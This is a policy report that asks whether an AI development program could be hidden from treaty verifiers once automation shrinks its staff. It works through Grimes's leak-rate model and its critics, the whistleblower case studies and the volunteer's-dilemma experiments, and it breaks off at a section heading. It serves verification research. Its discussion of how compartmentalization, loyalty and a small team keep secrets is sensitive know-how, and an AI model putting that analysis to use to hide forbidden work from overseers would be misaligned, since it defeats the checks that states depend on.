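# Program size and the chance of a leak: could a small, automated AI program be kept secret?

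## What a leak is, and why the number of people matters

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Arms control treaties depend on it, and a treaty limiting artificial intelligence would too. In the simplest case, two states agree to stop developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and one of them continues in secret. The other state can look for violations using satellites, spies and perhaps inspections of suspicious sites. It might also find out because someone who knows about the secret program talks.

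Several writers on AI agreements take seriously the hope that an insider will talk. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, concedes that known methods cannot rule out a hidden facility with full confidence, even one with the computing power of 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), though one that large would be hard to conceal. It suggests whistleblower programs as a complement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with separate American and Chinese verification efforts, also treats whistleblowers as an extra source of information and a deterrent. The hope is strongest when a forbidden program involves many people, since large groups rarely keep a secret for long. If AI systems did most of the research, a program that would otherwise need thousands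 of people might need only a few dozen trusted ones, and the other state would have to hope that one of them talks.

### The terms

A *covert program* is AI development that a state or company hides because an agreement forbids it or requires that it be declared. For example, a state has a covert program if it has promised to halt large training runs but continues them in an undeclared data center. So does a company that hides such runs from its own government.

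The *informed group* is the N people who know enough to reveal that the program exists and that it breaks the rules. It includes an official who signs the budget knowing what the money buys, but not an electrician who wires the building believing it will house a weather service, no matter how much of it he sees.

A *leak* is a disclosure by a member of the informed group, deliberate or accidental, that reveals the program to someone outside it. A scientist can leak by handing documents to a journalist or by leaving them on a train. The mathematical model of conspiracies in Grimes (2021), *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, includes both kinds of leak but excludes exposure by third parties. Discovery by satellite image is therefore not a leak, and the chance of a leak is only part of the chance of detection. A leak can also enlarge the informed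 group. If an engineer confides in her husband, she has leaked, and he can then leak too.

The *leak rate*, written p, is the chance that one informed person causes a leak in one year. A *person-year* is one informed person keeping the secret for one year, so 30 people over three years make 90 person-years, as do 90 people over one year. Multiplying person-years by p gives the average number of leaks. This report uses three program sizes as reference points, each over three years. The smallest is the 30 people who direct and understand the forbidden research (the research core). The second is 330 people, which adds those who finance, build, supply, power, guard or authorize it (the support ring). The third is 3,000 people, for research that humans still carry out. The three programs make 90, 990 and 9,000 person-years. At a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, chosen for easy arithmetic and not as an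 estimate, they would produce an average of 0.09, about one, and nine leaks.

*Compartmentalization* means giving each worker only the part of the secret that the job needs. An engineer might improve a training method in the belief that it serves a declared medical project. Done well, this means that far fewer people know the secret than work on the program. Grimes dismisses the idea for the conspiracies he studies, because outside scientists can test a false medical claim for themselves. His reason does not apply to a covert AI program, which makes no public claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), offers inspectors a better answer to compartmentalization. Employees who know nothing of a violation may still know facts that contradict what their employer has declared, and inspectors could find this out by showing them the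 declarations about their own work. Baker and colleagues do not claim that this would defeat a state that put great effort into compartmentalization and loyalty.

### Who learns, and who believes it

A leak can reach the public, a foreign intelligence service, or a verifier. Leaks to the public appear in newspapers or on the open internet. Leaks to a foreign intelligence service usually come through espionage, which *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, defines as officers collecting secret information from foreign agents. A verifier is the state or international body that checks whether others keep the agreement, and a leak could reach it if an employee told inspectors about a hidden data center.

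These audiences overlap. In a two-state agreement, the rival's intelligence service works for the verifier, and Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But a secret can easily reach one audience without reaching the others. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, because Soviet officials could read about the weapon before the American public had heard of it. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed information on the plutonium bomb design and on uranium enrichment to the Soviet Union, while the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage.

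People who pass on a secret usually intend it for a particular recipient. Most of the atomic spies acted from ideology, and telling a newspaper would not have served their purpose. An intelligence service that receives a secret also has reason to keep quiet, since acting on the information may expose the source. A third country could therefore know of a covert program for years while the treaty partner learned nothing. Baker and colleagues want whistleblowers to report to the verifier in confidence, so a verifier might also know of a violation that the public never hears about.

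A leak also has to be believed before it counts as detection. Baker and colleagues expect that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies will sometimes produce only suggestive evidence, and they describe escalating responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases a demand to switch off computing clusters during the investigation. How far the verifier can escalate depends on what the leaker can show. The address of a data center gives inspectors a place to visit, while a verbal account of a new training method gives them much less to investigate. Even a good tip may not lead to an inspection if inspections are politically risky. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions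 on Frontier AI Research* that no state has yet used this right.

The same problem arises inside companies. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about AI firms that might hide a period of very fast, automated progress, urges potential whistleblowers to work out in advance whom they would contact and what evidence would convince that person. Its author has become "a bit" more hopeful that whistleblowers could make credible claims, but holds this view loosely.

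### Machiavelli's claim and the two assumptions

The idea that larger secrets fail sooner is old. Machiavelli wrote in his *Discourses* (around 1517, book III, chapter 6) that many plots come to light at their very beginning, and that one kept secret by many men for a long time is "held to be a miraculous thing". He argued that a plotter can confide only in people who love him enough to risk death or in people who resent the prince. The plotter may find one or two of the first sort, but never many. The resentful are unreliable because they can trade their knowledge of the plot for the prince's favor. Others are careless. One conspirator against Alexander the Great told a youth he loved, who told his brother, who told the king. Machiavelli thought that with more than three or four accomplices, malice, imprudence or thoughtlessness would expose the plot.

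This evidence is thin. Historians can record only the plots that came to light, and Machiavelli himself names exceptions, among them the Pazzi plot against the Medici, which many people knew about and nobody exposed before the attack. His reasoning has held up better than his tally, and it adds two points to the proverb about secrets. He argues that the risk *per person* rises as the group grows, because a plotter recruits the most loyal people first. He also argues that time matters as much as numbers, since the plots that got safely past the planning stage were mostly those in which the accomplices had no time to reconsider. AI development takes months or years, so people in a covert program would have that time.

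Grimes quotes the same passage, along with Benjamin Franklin's remark that three may keep a secret if two of them are dead, and expresses the idea as an equation in which each conspirator has a small, constant chance of exposing the plot in any unit of time. The equation assumes that every member of the informed group has the same leak rate (*equal risk*) and that one person's silence or disclosure doesn't affect whether anyone else leaks (*independence*).

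The assumption that everyone is equally likely to leak matters a great deal for automated research, because automation would not remove people at random. Under that assumption, going from 3,000 people to 30 cuts the risk about a hundredfold. If Machiavelli is right about recruitment, the 30 who remain are the most loyal, and the risk falls by more than that. But the research core understands the program best and has the best evidence of it. *An International Agreement* suggests that people inside a secret violation may fear superintelligence. If so, the remaining 30 could be the most likely to leak, and the risk would fall by less than a hundredfold.

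Data on actual whistleblowers suggest that people differ in how likely they are to leak, but do not settle whether this makes a leak more or less likely here. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found at least partly moral motives in 87% or more of its cases, and retaliation against the whistleblower in 57 to 67%. People vary in both conscience and the ability to bear retaliation. However, the 30 cases include only people who spoke, so they don't show how many colleagues in the same position kept quiet. The leak rate may also depend on the secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* ties the risk of a leak to the magnitude of what is hidden as well as to the number of people who know.

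Independence is doubtful for more ordinary reasons. Colleagues on a secret project share an employer, a vetting process, a set of threats and often a conviction that the work is right. If they would all react alike, a group of 3,000 would leak hardly more often than a group of 30. People may also stay silent because they expect somebody else to speak, which would lower the leak rate as the group grows. Conversely, one disclosure may encourage others. Machiavelli described a grimmer version, in which a plot is lost once the prince arrests two conspirators, because no two people can make all their statements agree.

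### Checking compliance through people

Inspectors who interview staff rely on a milder form of the same effect. Baker and colleagues group interviews, whistleblower programs and national intelligence activities as *personnel-based verification*, which checks compliance through people and relies on the difficulty of getting a large group to collude without a leak. Whistleblower programs give employees a protected way to report a violation. In interviews, employees may reveal one without meaning to, for instance because their accounts conflict. National intelligence activities seek evidence without the inspected state's cooperation, through human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations. States could use all three at fairly short notice, whereas devices that monitor AI chips still need years of development or at least a good deal of testing. Nobody knows how well the three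 would work, because that depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. The number of potential accomplices has so far been large. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. They warn that automation could reduce the number, although leaders, data center builders and human overseers may remain. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that once AI systems are capable enough at research, a violator will need computing power but no longer need human experts. He also thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the best ways to find covert projects, and automation would weaken both.

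No covert AI program is available for study, so evidence on how size relates to leaks has to come from elsewhere. Mathematical models can show what a given leak rate implies for a group of a given size, but they cannot supply the rate. Game theory and laboratory experiments can test whether people in larger groups are less likely to speak up, but the stakes in experiments are far lower than prison or exile. Historians have closely examined leaks from the Manhattan Project, but it was a single, very large program run under wartime conditions that may not recur.

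Other secret state programs widen the sample, but the known cases overstate how often secrets fail because programs that never came to light are missing. Statistics on spies, cartels and corporate fraud come closest to a rate per person, but they have the opposite bias. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, notes that the best insiders may never be found and that organizations mistake the absence of evidence for evidence of absence. A count of convicted spies is therefore a minimum of the true number. Leaks from AI laboratories involve the kind of people who would staff a covert program, but those people have worked for private companies, where no treaty made their research a crime and no state security service watched them.

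## The constant-rate model of conspiracies and its critics

Grimes first published the equation he applied to COVID-19 theories in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would need so many accomplices that one of them would have talked by now. He had very large groups in mind, but the formula can be applied to a group of any size, so it gives a first estimate of how quickly the risk of a leak falls as the group shrinks.

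### From one person's silence to a formula

Take one informed person with a leak rate of p. The chance that this person stays silent all year is 1 − p. If N people act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one of them leaks is whatever remains:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 100 people and a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, φ is 9.5%. It is slightly below 10% because in some years two or more people would leak, and the formula counts each of those years only once.

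To get from one year to t years, Grimes treats leaks as a Poisson process, the standard description of rare events that occur at a steady average rate and do not influence one another. Cars arriving at a traffic light are one of his examples. If such a process produces m events on average, the chance of seeing none at all is exp(−m), which means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −m. Grimes takes φ as the average number of leaks per year, so t years bring tφ leaks on average. The chance L that the secret has come out by then is

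L = 1 − exp(−tφ) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

For the same 100 people over ten years, L is 61%.

A simpler version is accurate enough when p times N is small, because φ is then almost equal to pN:

L ≈ 1 − exp(−pNt)

Nt is the number of person-years. When pNt is below about 0.1, L is close to pNt, so halving the group roughly halves the risk.

Besides equal and independent people, the formula assumes that a single leak by any conspirator ends the secret.

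### Leak rates from three scandals

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals that insiders exposed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed how widely the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting data on internet users. Grimes calls this scandal PRISM, after one of the NSA's programs. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which the US Public Health Service had observed Black men with the disease and withheld penicillin from them. In 1998, by Grimes's dating, Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic testing at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that had helped convict innocent people.

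A secret that came out after six years may have been likely or unlikely to come out by then. Grimes assumes that a secret that came out after t years had at least an even chance of doing so by then. Setting L to exactly 0.5 gives the smallest p that fits this assumption.

For PRISM he assumed that 30,000 people, the entire staff of the NSA, kept the secret for six years. If L is 0.5, exp(−6φ) is 0.5, so 6φ is ln 2, about 0.693, and φ is 0.1155. The chance that all 30,000 people stayed silent for a year was therefore 0.8845. The 30,000th root of 0.8845 is 0.99999591, so p is 1 minus that, or 4.09 in a million. The simpler formula, 0.693 divided by 180,000 person-years, gives a similar 3.85 in a million.

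| Case | People assumed | Years until exposure | Leak rate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The PRISM and Tuskegee rates are close because their assumed person-years happen to be close (180,000 and 167,500), so the agreement does not confirm either rate. The FBI case has only 3,000 person-years, and its rate is 60 times PRISM's.

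Grimes used the PRISM rate in his later calculations because it was the lowest, and so the most favorable to conspirators. He calculated how many people could share a secret while keeping the chance of a leak to 5%. The last column below shows this report's own version of that calculation, using the FBI rate.

| Years | Largest group at the PRISM rate | Largest group at the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
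| 5 | 2,531 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,257 | 21 |
| 25 | 502 | 8 |
| 50 | 251 | 4 |
| 100 | 125 | 2 |

The paper's running text has 2,521 for five years, which matches the formula. The limit in every row is roughly 12,500 person-years in the PRISM column and about 210 in the FBI column.

Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more soon become untenable. The same rate makes small ones look very unlikely to be exposed. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, a critique of such arguments, put 100 people into the formula and found a 4% chance of exposure within a century, rising to 95% only after about 7,327 years. With the FBI rate, the same 100 people have a 91% chance of exposure within a century (own arithmetic). Both rates come from Grimes's own table, so the result for a group of this size depends heavily on the choice of p.

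### The mistake about shrinking groups

Some secrets concern a single past event and need no new accomplices, so the number of people who know falls as they die. To cover these secrets, Grimes let N change with time and put the changing N into the equation above, which is valid only for a constant rate. For year ten, the equation then used the number of conspirators still alive in year ten as if it had been the number from the start. His published curves rose and then fell. With 5,000 conspirators at first, their number halving every ten years, and a leak rate of 5 in a million, the chance that the secret had come out peaked at 12% after 14 years and then declined.

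A chance that accumulates over time cannot decline, because a secret that is out stays out. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, explained the error and compared it to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life. The commenter, Jonathan Jones, credited Adam Jacobs with spotting the underlying flaw. Grimes replied within an hour and a half and called the observation useful. The journalist Martin Robbins found the same mistake by simulating the process on a computer. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, wrote that several statisticians agreed with him. (The page carries a 2017 date, but he wrote the article within days of the paper's appearance.)

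Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the risk year by year using the number of conspirators still alive. For the 5,000 conspirators above, the corrected chance of a leak is about 20% after 14 years and levels off near 30% (own arithmetic). Grimes also withdrew his equation for the date of greatest exposure because the corrected curves have no peak.

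He also changed the 5% threshold for a single past event from about 650 participants with an average age of 40 to 1,328 participants "within 10 years". The new figure is higher only because it covers a shorter period. Over the participants' whole lives, the corrected formula gives a limit of about 380 (own arithmetic, with his mortality figures). His results for groups of constant size did not change, because the original and corrected equations are identical for them.

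The corrected version is also right for a group that grows, which is more likely in a covert AI program because people who leave still know the secret. If a program with 30 posts replaces ten people after its first year and ten more after its second, 50 people know the secret in the third year, and the program has accumulated 120 person-years by the end of that year instead of 90.

In the comment thread, Robbins argued that without the faulty part, the paper contained only a standard probability curve with unsupported numbers in it. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor, answered that nobody seemed to have applied the curve to conspiracies before and that three estimates of p were better than none. Richard Tol, another commenter, thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. None of the three disputed the curve itself for a group of constant size.

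### A floor at three years

The correction did not remove a peculiarity in that curve. φ is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, but Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks per year, which has no such limit. For example, a million people with a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 leaks a year. Capping the average at one leak a year means that L can never exceed 1 − exp(−t), so it cannot reach 95% in less than 3.0 years (own arithmetic), however many people know the secret.

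The cap distorts the results for the largest groups in the 2016 paper. Grimes found that a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people would reach a 95% chance of failure after 3.68 years, and a hidden cancer cure involving 714,000 people after 3.17 years. Both times are close to the floor. Without the cap, 1 − exp(−pNt) gives 1.8 years for the hoax and 1.0 year for the cure.

In his 2021 paper Grimes counted in weeks and used a leak rate of 7.69 in 100 million per week. This caps the model at one leak per week, and the shortest possible time to a 95% chance of a leak drops from three years to three weeks. In 2016 he calculated that eight drug companies with 714,000 employees would reach 95% after 3.17 years, or 165 weeks. In 2021 he had fourteen companies with 886,640 employees reaching it after 45 weeks. The 2021 workforce was 24% larger, but putting it into the yearly formula gives 3.1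 years (own arithmetic), so nearly the whole difference comes from the change of unit.

None of this much affects a group of a few dozen, because the cap has a noticeable effect only when the expected number of leaks per year is a sizeable fraction of one. With 50 people at the FBI rate, the expected number is 0.0123 a year and φ is 0.0122. The difference matters for human-run research, where 3,000 people at the FBI rate would produce an expected 0.74 leaks a year, while φ is 0.52. The simpler formula, 1 − exp(−pNt), has no cap and is the better choice at every size.

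### Who counted as knowing

The first problem with Grimes's estimate of p is that his headcounts seem too large. He uses 30,000 people for PRISM but admits that far fewer probably knew about it. For Tuskegee, he uses the present-day officer corps of the whole Public Health Service, although the study belonged to its much smaller venereal disease division. For the FBI, he uses the modern forensic staff, although only 28 analysts worked on the microscopic hair comparisons at the center of the scandal.

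Robbins thinks that only hundreds of people, or even tens, may have known about PRISM. If 300 people knew, the PRISM rate rises from 4 in a million to 4 in 10,000, and if 30 knew, it rises to 4 in 1,000 (own arithmetic). Counting only the 28 hair analysts also brings the FBI rate to about 4 in 1,000.

Grimes deliberately overestimated N for the exposed conspiracies from which he estimated p. Too large an N makes p too small, so secrets look easier to keep, and he wanted his conclusion to hold even then. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes also overcounted the alleged conspirators. Grimes assumes that all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have known that the moon landing was a fake. Hagen, an independent scholar, sees no reason why more than a few hundred would have been in a position to reveal it, which would make Grimes's count about a thousand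 times too high. He adds that every institution is part of a larger one, and that counting all of NASA as informed is silly in the same way as counting the whole federal government, though less so.

The two overcounts push Grimes's estimate in opposite directions. Because he derives p by dividing by PRISM's person-years, his formula in effect compares a secret's person-years with PRISM's. By that formula, a secret with as many person-years as PRISM has a 50% chance of coming out, one with twice as many has a 75% chance, and so on. Inflating both headcounts tenfold would not change his answer. For the moon landing, nobody can say which headcount was inflated more.

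Applying the PRISM rate to a careful count of the people in a covert AI program would understate the chance of a leak. The careful count rightly includes only people who know the secret, while the PRISM rate is based on everyone on the NSA's payroll. If only a few hundred people knew about PRISM, the error could be a factor of a hundred or more. Before using such rates, a verifier would have to recount the people in the old cases by the same standard.

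Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M R. X. Dentith that none of the three scandals fits the model, because no conspirator exposed any of them. Whitehurst reported fraud he had taken no part in, Buxtun learned of the syphilis study through his job, and Snowden found out about a program that others had devised. Hagen considers this slightly unfair, since all three worked inside or for the institution concerned. The distinction hardly matters to a verifier, because anyone who comes across a covert program at work and understands what it is belongs to the informed group, whether or not anyone meant to tell them.

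The duration of the Tuskegee secret is also disputed. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin was known to work and, in his view, the study became unethical. Hagen replies that the doctors had deceived the men since 1932, and that what matters is how long people kept the secret, whether or not it was unethical. Counting 40 years instead of 25 would lower the rate to about 2.6 in a million (own arithmetic), below the PRISM rate that Grimes took as his lowest.

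Hagen regards this as a simple proof that the argument fails. If 6,700 people kept a secret for 40 years, nobody can dismiss a theory about a similarly sized group because of the group's size alone. The proof works against Grimes because it uses his own headcount. But it is weak evidence about secrecy because, as Hagen himself stresses, the researchers published their results in medical journals throughout.

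### Secrets that never came out

Grimes, like Machiavelli, could only use exposed conspiracies. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to the "toupee fallacy", in which people conclude that all toupees look fake because they don't notice the convincing ones. The philosopher David Coady, whom Hagen follows here, concludes that nobody knows what fraction of conspiracies are exposed.

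The leak rate p could be much lower if similar programs have stayed secret. Suppose the NSA had run ten programs like PRISM for six years each and only one had come out. The chance of exposure within six years would then be about 10% instead of 50%, and p would fall from 4 in a million to about 0.6 in a million. With 99 undiscovered programs for every exposed one, it would fall to about 0.06 in a million. The numbers of undiscovered programs here are invented, and no one knows the real ones.

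Three scandals would be too few to estimate the leak rate precisely, even if the headcounts were exact and no cases had stayed hidden. If 30,000 people knew a secret that came out after six years, the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate runs from about 0.14 to 20 in a million (own arithmetic). Robbins adds that all three scandals are American, two come from agencies where secrecy is part of the job, and none involves a conspiracy of ten or twenty people.

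Ross argues that Grimes can treat the PRISM rate as the lowest possible only by assuming that no group could be more discreet than the people who knew about PRISM. Others might face harsher penalties for talking, or their leaders might choose more carefully whom to tell. Ross doubts that adding more exposed conspiracies would fix this, since the ones that stayed hidden may have done so because they differed in these ways. Experiments would not solve the problem either, because researchers would have to recruit people with a talent for dishonesty and threaten them with ruin if they talked, which no ethics board would allow.

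Grimes anticipated some of this. He concedes that using exposed conspiracies may have made his estimate of p too high, but he thinks his generous headcounts more than offset this and that the true rate for most conspiracies is probably much higher. He points to Watergate, which was small and came out quickly. In his 2021 paper, he repeats that his rate was the lowest realistic one. He also varied p and the headcount widely in that paper and found that a secret lasts only if both are small.

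The Watergate example has the same problem, since it too is a publicly known conspiracy. Whether inflated headcounts outweigh the missing cases depends on how many cases are missing, which Grimes does not know. Still, the two biases run in opposite directions. Historical research can reduce the bias from headcounts, but it can reduce the bias from missing cases only where archives eventually open.

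Grimes also suggests that secrets that last probably do so because few people know them, and that those people need not be unusually good at keeping quiet. This is a guess, as he has no data on secrets that lasted. If he is right, a verifier would be less likely to learn of an automated program through a leak, because fewer people would know about it.

### When a leak changes nothing

The philosopher Brian Keeley made a version of the argument without numbers in 1999, before the model existed. He argued that believers in a long-standing conspiracy have to explain why investigators and reporters have found nothing. Usually they do so by adding the investigators and reporters to the plot, until there is hardly an institution left to trust. In passing, he claimed that modern bureaucracies contain too many people with too many agendas to hold an explosive secret for long. He was discussing a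 theory that federal agents had a hand in the Oklahoma City bombing, and he found it impossible to believe that not one agent stationed there would have told the press, or at least a lover or a relative. Ross lists the threats to secrecy that Keeley had in mind: conspirators who are careless, feel guilty, or want a book deal or a plea bargain, and journalists and government investigators looking from outside.

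Hagen replies that Keeley offers disbelief instead of evidence. Nobody knows how many secrets of this kind people tell their lovers, because most such confidences go no further. Intelligence agencies presumably run covert operations all the time, and these operations seem to be exposed fairly rarely. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who wrote that some people keep secrets professionally and shouldn't be confused with talkative politicians.

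Hagen makes a stronger case about what happens after somebody talks. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress got involved, but not much came of it. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information, but the agency's spying was still not acknowledged as fact. They lacked the proof that Snowden had. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included Bill Jenkins of the Public Health Service sent an editorial denouncing the study to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and nothing happened. Buxtun himself needed several attempts to expose the study.

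So in two of Grimes's three cases, people talked before the leak that convinced the public, which contradicts his assumption that any leak is enough. His p is the rate of convincing leaks, and the rate of all leaks must be higher. The rate that matters to a verifier lies somewhere between the two, since a verifier can at least investigate an unproven claim. Hagen's point about confidences that go no further also has less force here, because a foreign intelligence service employs people to find out what officials tell their lovers and relatives.

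### Equal and independent people

Grimes accepts that p probably varies a great deal from one conspiracy to another, depending on how much its members have invested in it. Differences between people within a single conspiracy matter little if they act independently and their individual rates are low, because the chance of a leak then depends only on the sum of those rates. Twenty people with a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 each are about as risky as one person with a rate of 1 in 50 and 19 who would never talk. Assuming equal risk becomes a serious error when the average rate changes with the size of the group, for example because the organizers choose the most loyal people first, as Machiavelli expected.

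The formula also assumes that people leak independently of one another, which overstates the chance of a leak if colleagues share an attitude to the project. Suppose that 1,000 people must keep a secret for three years and each has, on average, a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it per year. The formula gives a 95% chance of a leak. Now suppose that in half of all such projects nobody would ever talk, and in the other half everyone has twice the average rate. The average is unchanged, but the chance of a leak falls to 50%. For 20 people, the same change lowers the chance only from 5.8% to 5.7% (own arithmetic). Shared loyalty therefore protects large groups much more than small ones. It makes a program of thousands harder to detect than the formula implies and reduces the advantage that a program of dozens would have over it.

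Grimes modeled only one interaction between conspirators, panic. He reasoned that if conspirators quickly disappeared, the rest would become frightened and p would rise, so getting rid of accomplices would be unlikely to protect a secret. He left other interactions to future work and suggested simulating individuals with different traits who respond to one another. Game theorists have since examined one such response, in which people stay silent because they hope somebody else will speak.

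## Whether people in larger groups are less likely to speak: game theory and experiments

In Grimes's model, each person has the same leak rate whether the group has 30 members or 3,000. That would be wrong if people in large groups leave it to others to speak. The rates Grimes took from whole organizations such as the NSA would then be too low for a small research core, where nobody can assume that a colleague will act.

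Psychologists call this reluctance the *bystander effect*, and they began to study it because of a news story that was partly false. After the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964, the press claimed that almost 40 neighbors had watched and that none had called the police. Later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but the experiments that the story inspired did find an effect. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had an assistant fake a seizure, and a subject was less likely to report it when more bystanders seemed to be present. But Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, points out that each group contained only one real subject, so the experiment could not show how often a whole group would have failed to report the seizure. This matters to a verifier because a larger group can be more likely to produce a report even if each member is less likely to speak. If people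 decide independently, and the chance that each one speaks falls from 60% in a group of three to 40% in a group of six, the chance that somebody speaks still rises slightly, from 94% to 95%.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled the problem as a game. Each of N people decides, without consulting the others, whether to act. Everyone gains b if at least one person acts and nothing if nobody does. Each person who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. In a covert program, b would be what exposing the violation is worth to each member, and c would be the punishment a whistleblower expects. Each member would like somebody else to speak, but would rather speak than have nobody do it.

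Suppose everyone acts with the same probability q. A person who acts gets b − c for certain. A person who stays silent gets b only if at least one of the other N − 1 people acts, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − q)^(N−1). In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behavior. People who sometimes act and sometimes don't must therefore find the two options equally good:

b − c = b(1 − (1 − q)^(N−1))

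This gives (1 − q)^(N−1) = c/b. Each person stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that all N people stay silent is

(1 − q)^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The exponent is 2 for two people and falls toward 1 as the group grows. Because c/b is less than 1, the chance that nobody speaks rises toward c/b as the exponent falls. The table gives results for a cost of speaking that is half the value of exposure (own arithmetic).

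| People | Chance that a given person speaks | Average number who speak | Chance that somebody speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 75% |
| 3 | 29% | 0.88 | 65% |
| 30 | 2.4% | 0.71 | 51% |
| 330 | 0.21% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.02% | 0.69 | 50% |

In large groups, each person's chance of speaking falls almost exactly as fast as the group grows, so the average number who speak barely changes. If people behaved like this, replacing 3,000 researchers with 30 would not reduce a state's risk of a leak.

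The game assumes that every member wants the program exposed and would speak if nobody else would. Many members of a covert program would never speak, because they believe in the work or fear prison too much. N should therefore count only the remaining members, the dissenters. Suppose that one member in 100 is a dissenter and that dissenters know how many of them there are. A program of 3,000 has about 30, and the chance that one of them speaks is 51%. A random group of 30 has no dissenter 74% of the time. But a lone dissenter has nobody to rely on and always speaks, so cutting the program from 3,000 members to 30 only halves the chance of a report, to about 25% (own arithmetic).

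Diekmann observed that the game has a definite answer to how a rational player should act only if players can communicate freely. They can then agree on one volunteer. Real dissenters could not easily do this, because they would not know how many others there were, and finding out would be dangerous, since a colleague might report the attempt. The game also has equilibria in which exactly one person always acts and everyone else relies on them, whatever the size of the group. A team might, for example, expect its most outspoken critic to be the one who talks.

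*The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) examines a version of the game in which the cost of volunteering falls as more people volunteer, as it might for employees who go public together. When the cost is low enough, the chance that somebody acts can rise with the size of the group.

### What people did in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), people played the game 20 times in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as in Diekmann's equilibrium. But larger groups more often had at least one volunteer, the opposite of what the equilibrium implies.

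Goeree and his coauthors explain the result by adding noise to the equilibrium. People usually choose the option that earns them more, but not always, so each has some chance of volunteering even when it earns them less. This hardly matters in a pair, but in a group of 100, a 2% chance per person is enough for somebody to volunteer 87% of the time (own arithmetic). Goeree and his coauthors also found large differences between individuals in how readily they volunteered.

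Kopányi-Peuker tested larger groups. She had 648 people in linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia decide once whether to volunteer, knowing the exact size of their group. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group earned €10, and each volunteer paid €5 in some groups and €8 in others. The table compares the share who volunteered with the equilibrium share from the formula above.

| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Equilibrium at €5 | Volunteered at €8 | Equilibrium at €8 |
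|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| about 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

Groups of three produced a volunteer 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher one, while all the larger groups, which had at least 15 people, produced at least one. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so their successes alone would prove little. The individual decisions are better evidence. In the group of 103 people, the equilibrium implies an average of 0.7 volunteers, but about 22 volunteered.

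From the smallest groups to the largest, the share who volunteered fell by about a third at the lower cost and hardly at all at the higher one. Kopányi-Peuker also describes an earlier experiment by Axel Franzen, in which 203 people had between 1 and 100 co-players. The volunteering rate did not fall steadily with group size there either, and it was again above the equilibrium. If the leak rate per person were a third lower in a program of 3,000 than in a program of 30, the smaller program would have 1/67 as many leaks on average, instead of 1/100. The bystander effect would then be a modest correction to Grimes's assumption.

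People in these groups could not wait to see whether somebody else would volunteer. In a 2017 experiment that Kopányi-Peuker also summarizes, Babcock and colleagues gave groups of three people two minutes to find a volunteer and ended the round as soon as somebody came forward. About 84% of the groups succeeded, about two-thirds of them only in the last moments. A covert program has no such deadline, so people who would all prefer somebody else to speak might wait for years. A leak after the system is finished is much less useful to a verifier than an early one.

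### Speaking for gain and speaking for others

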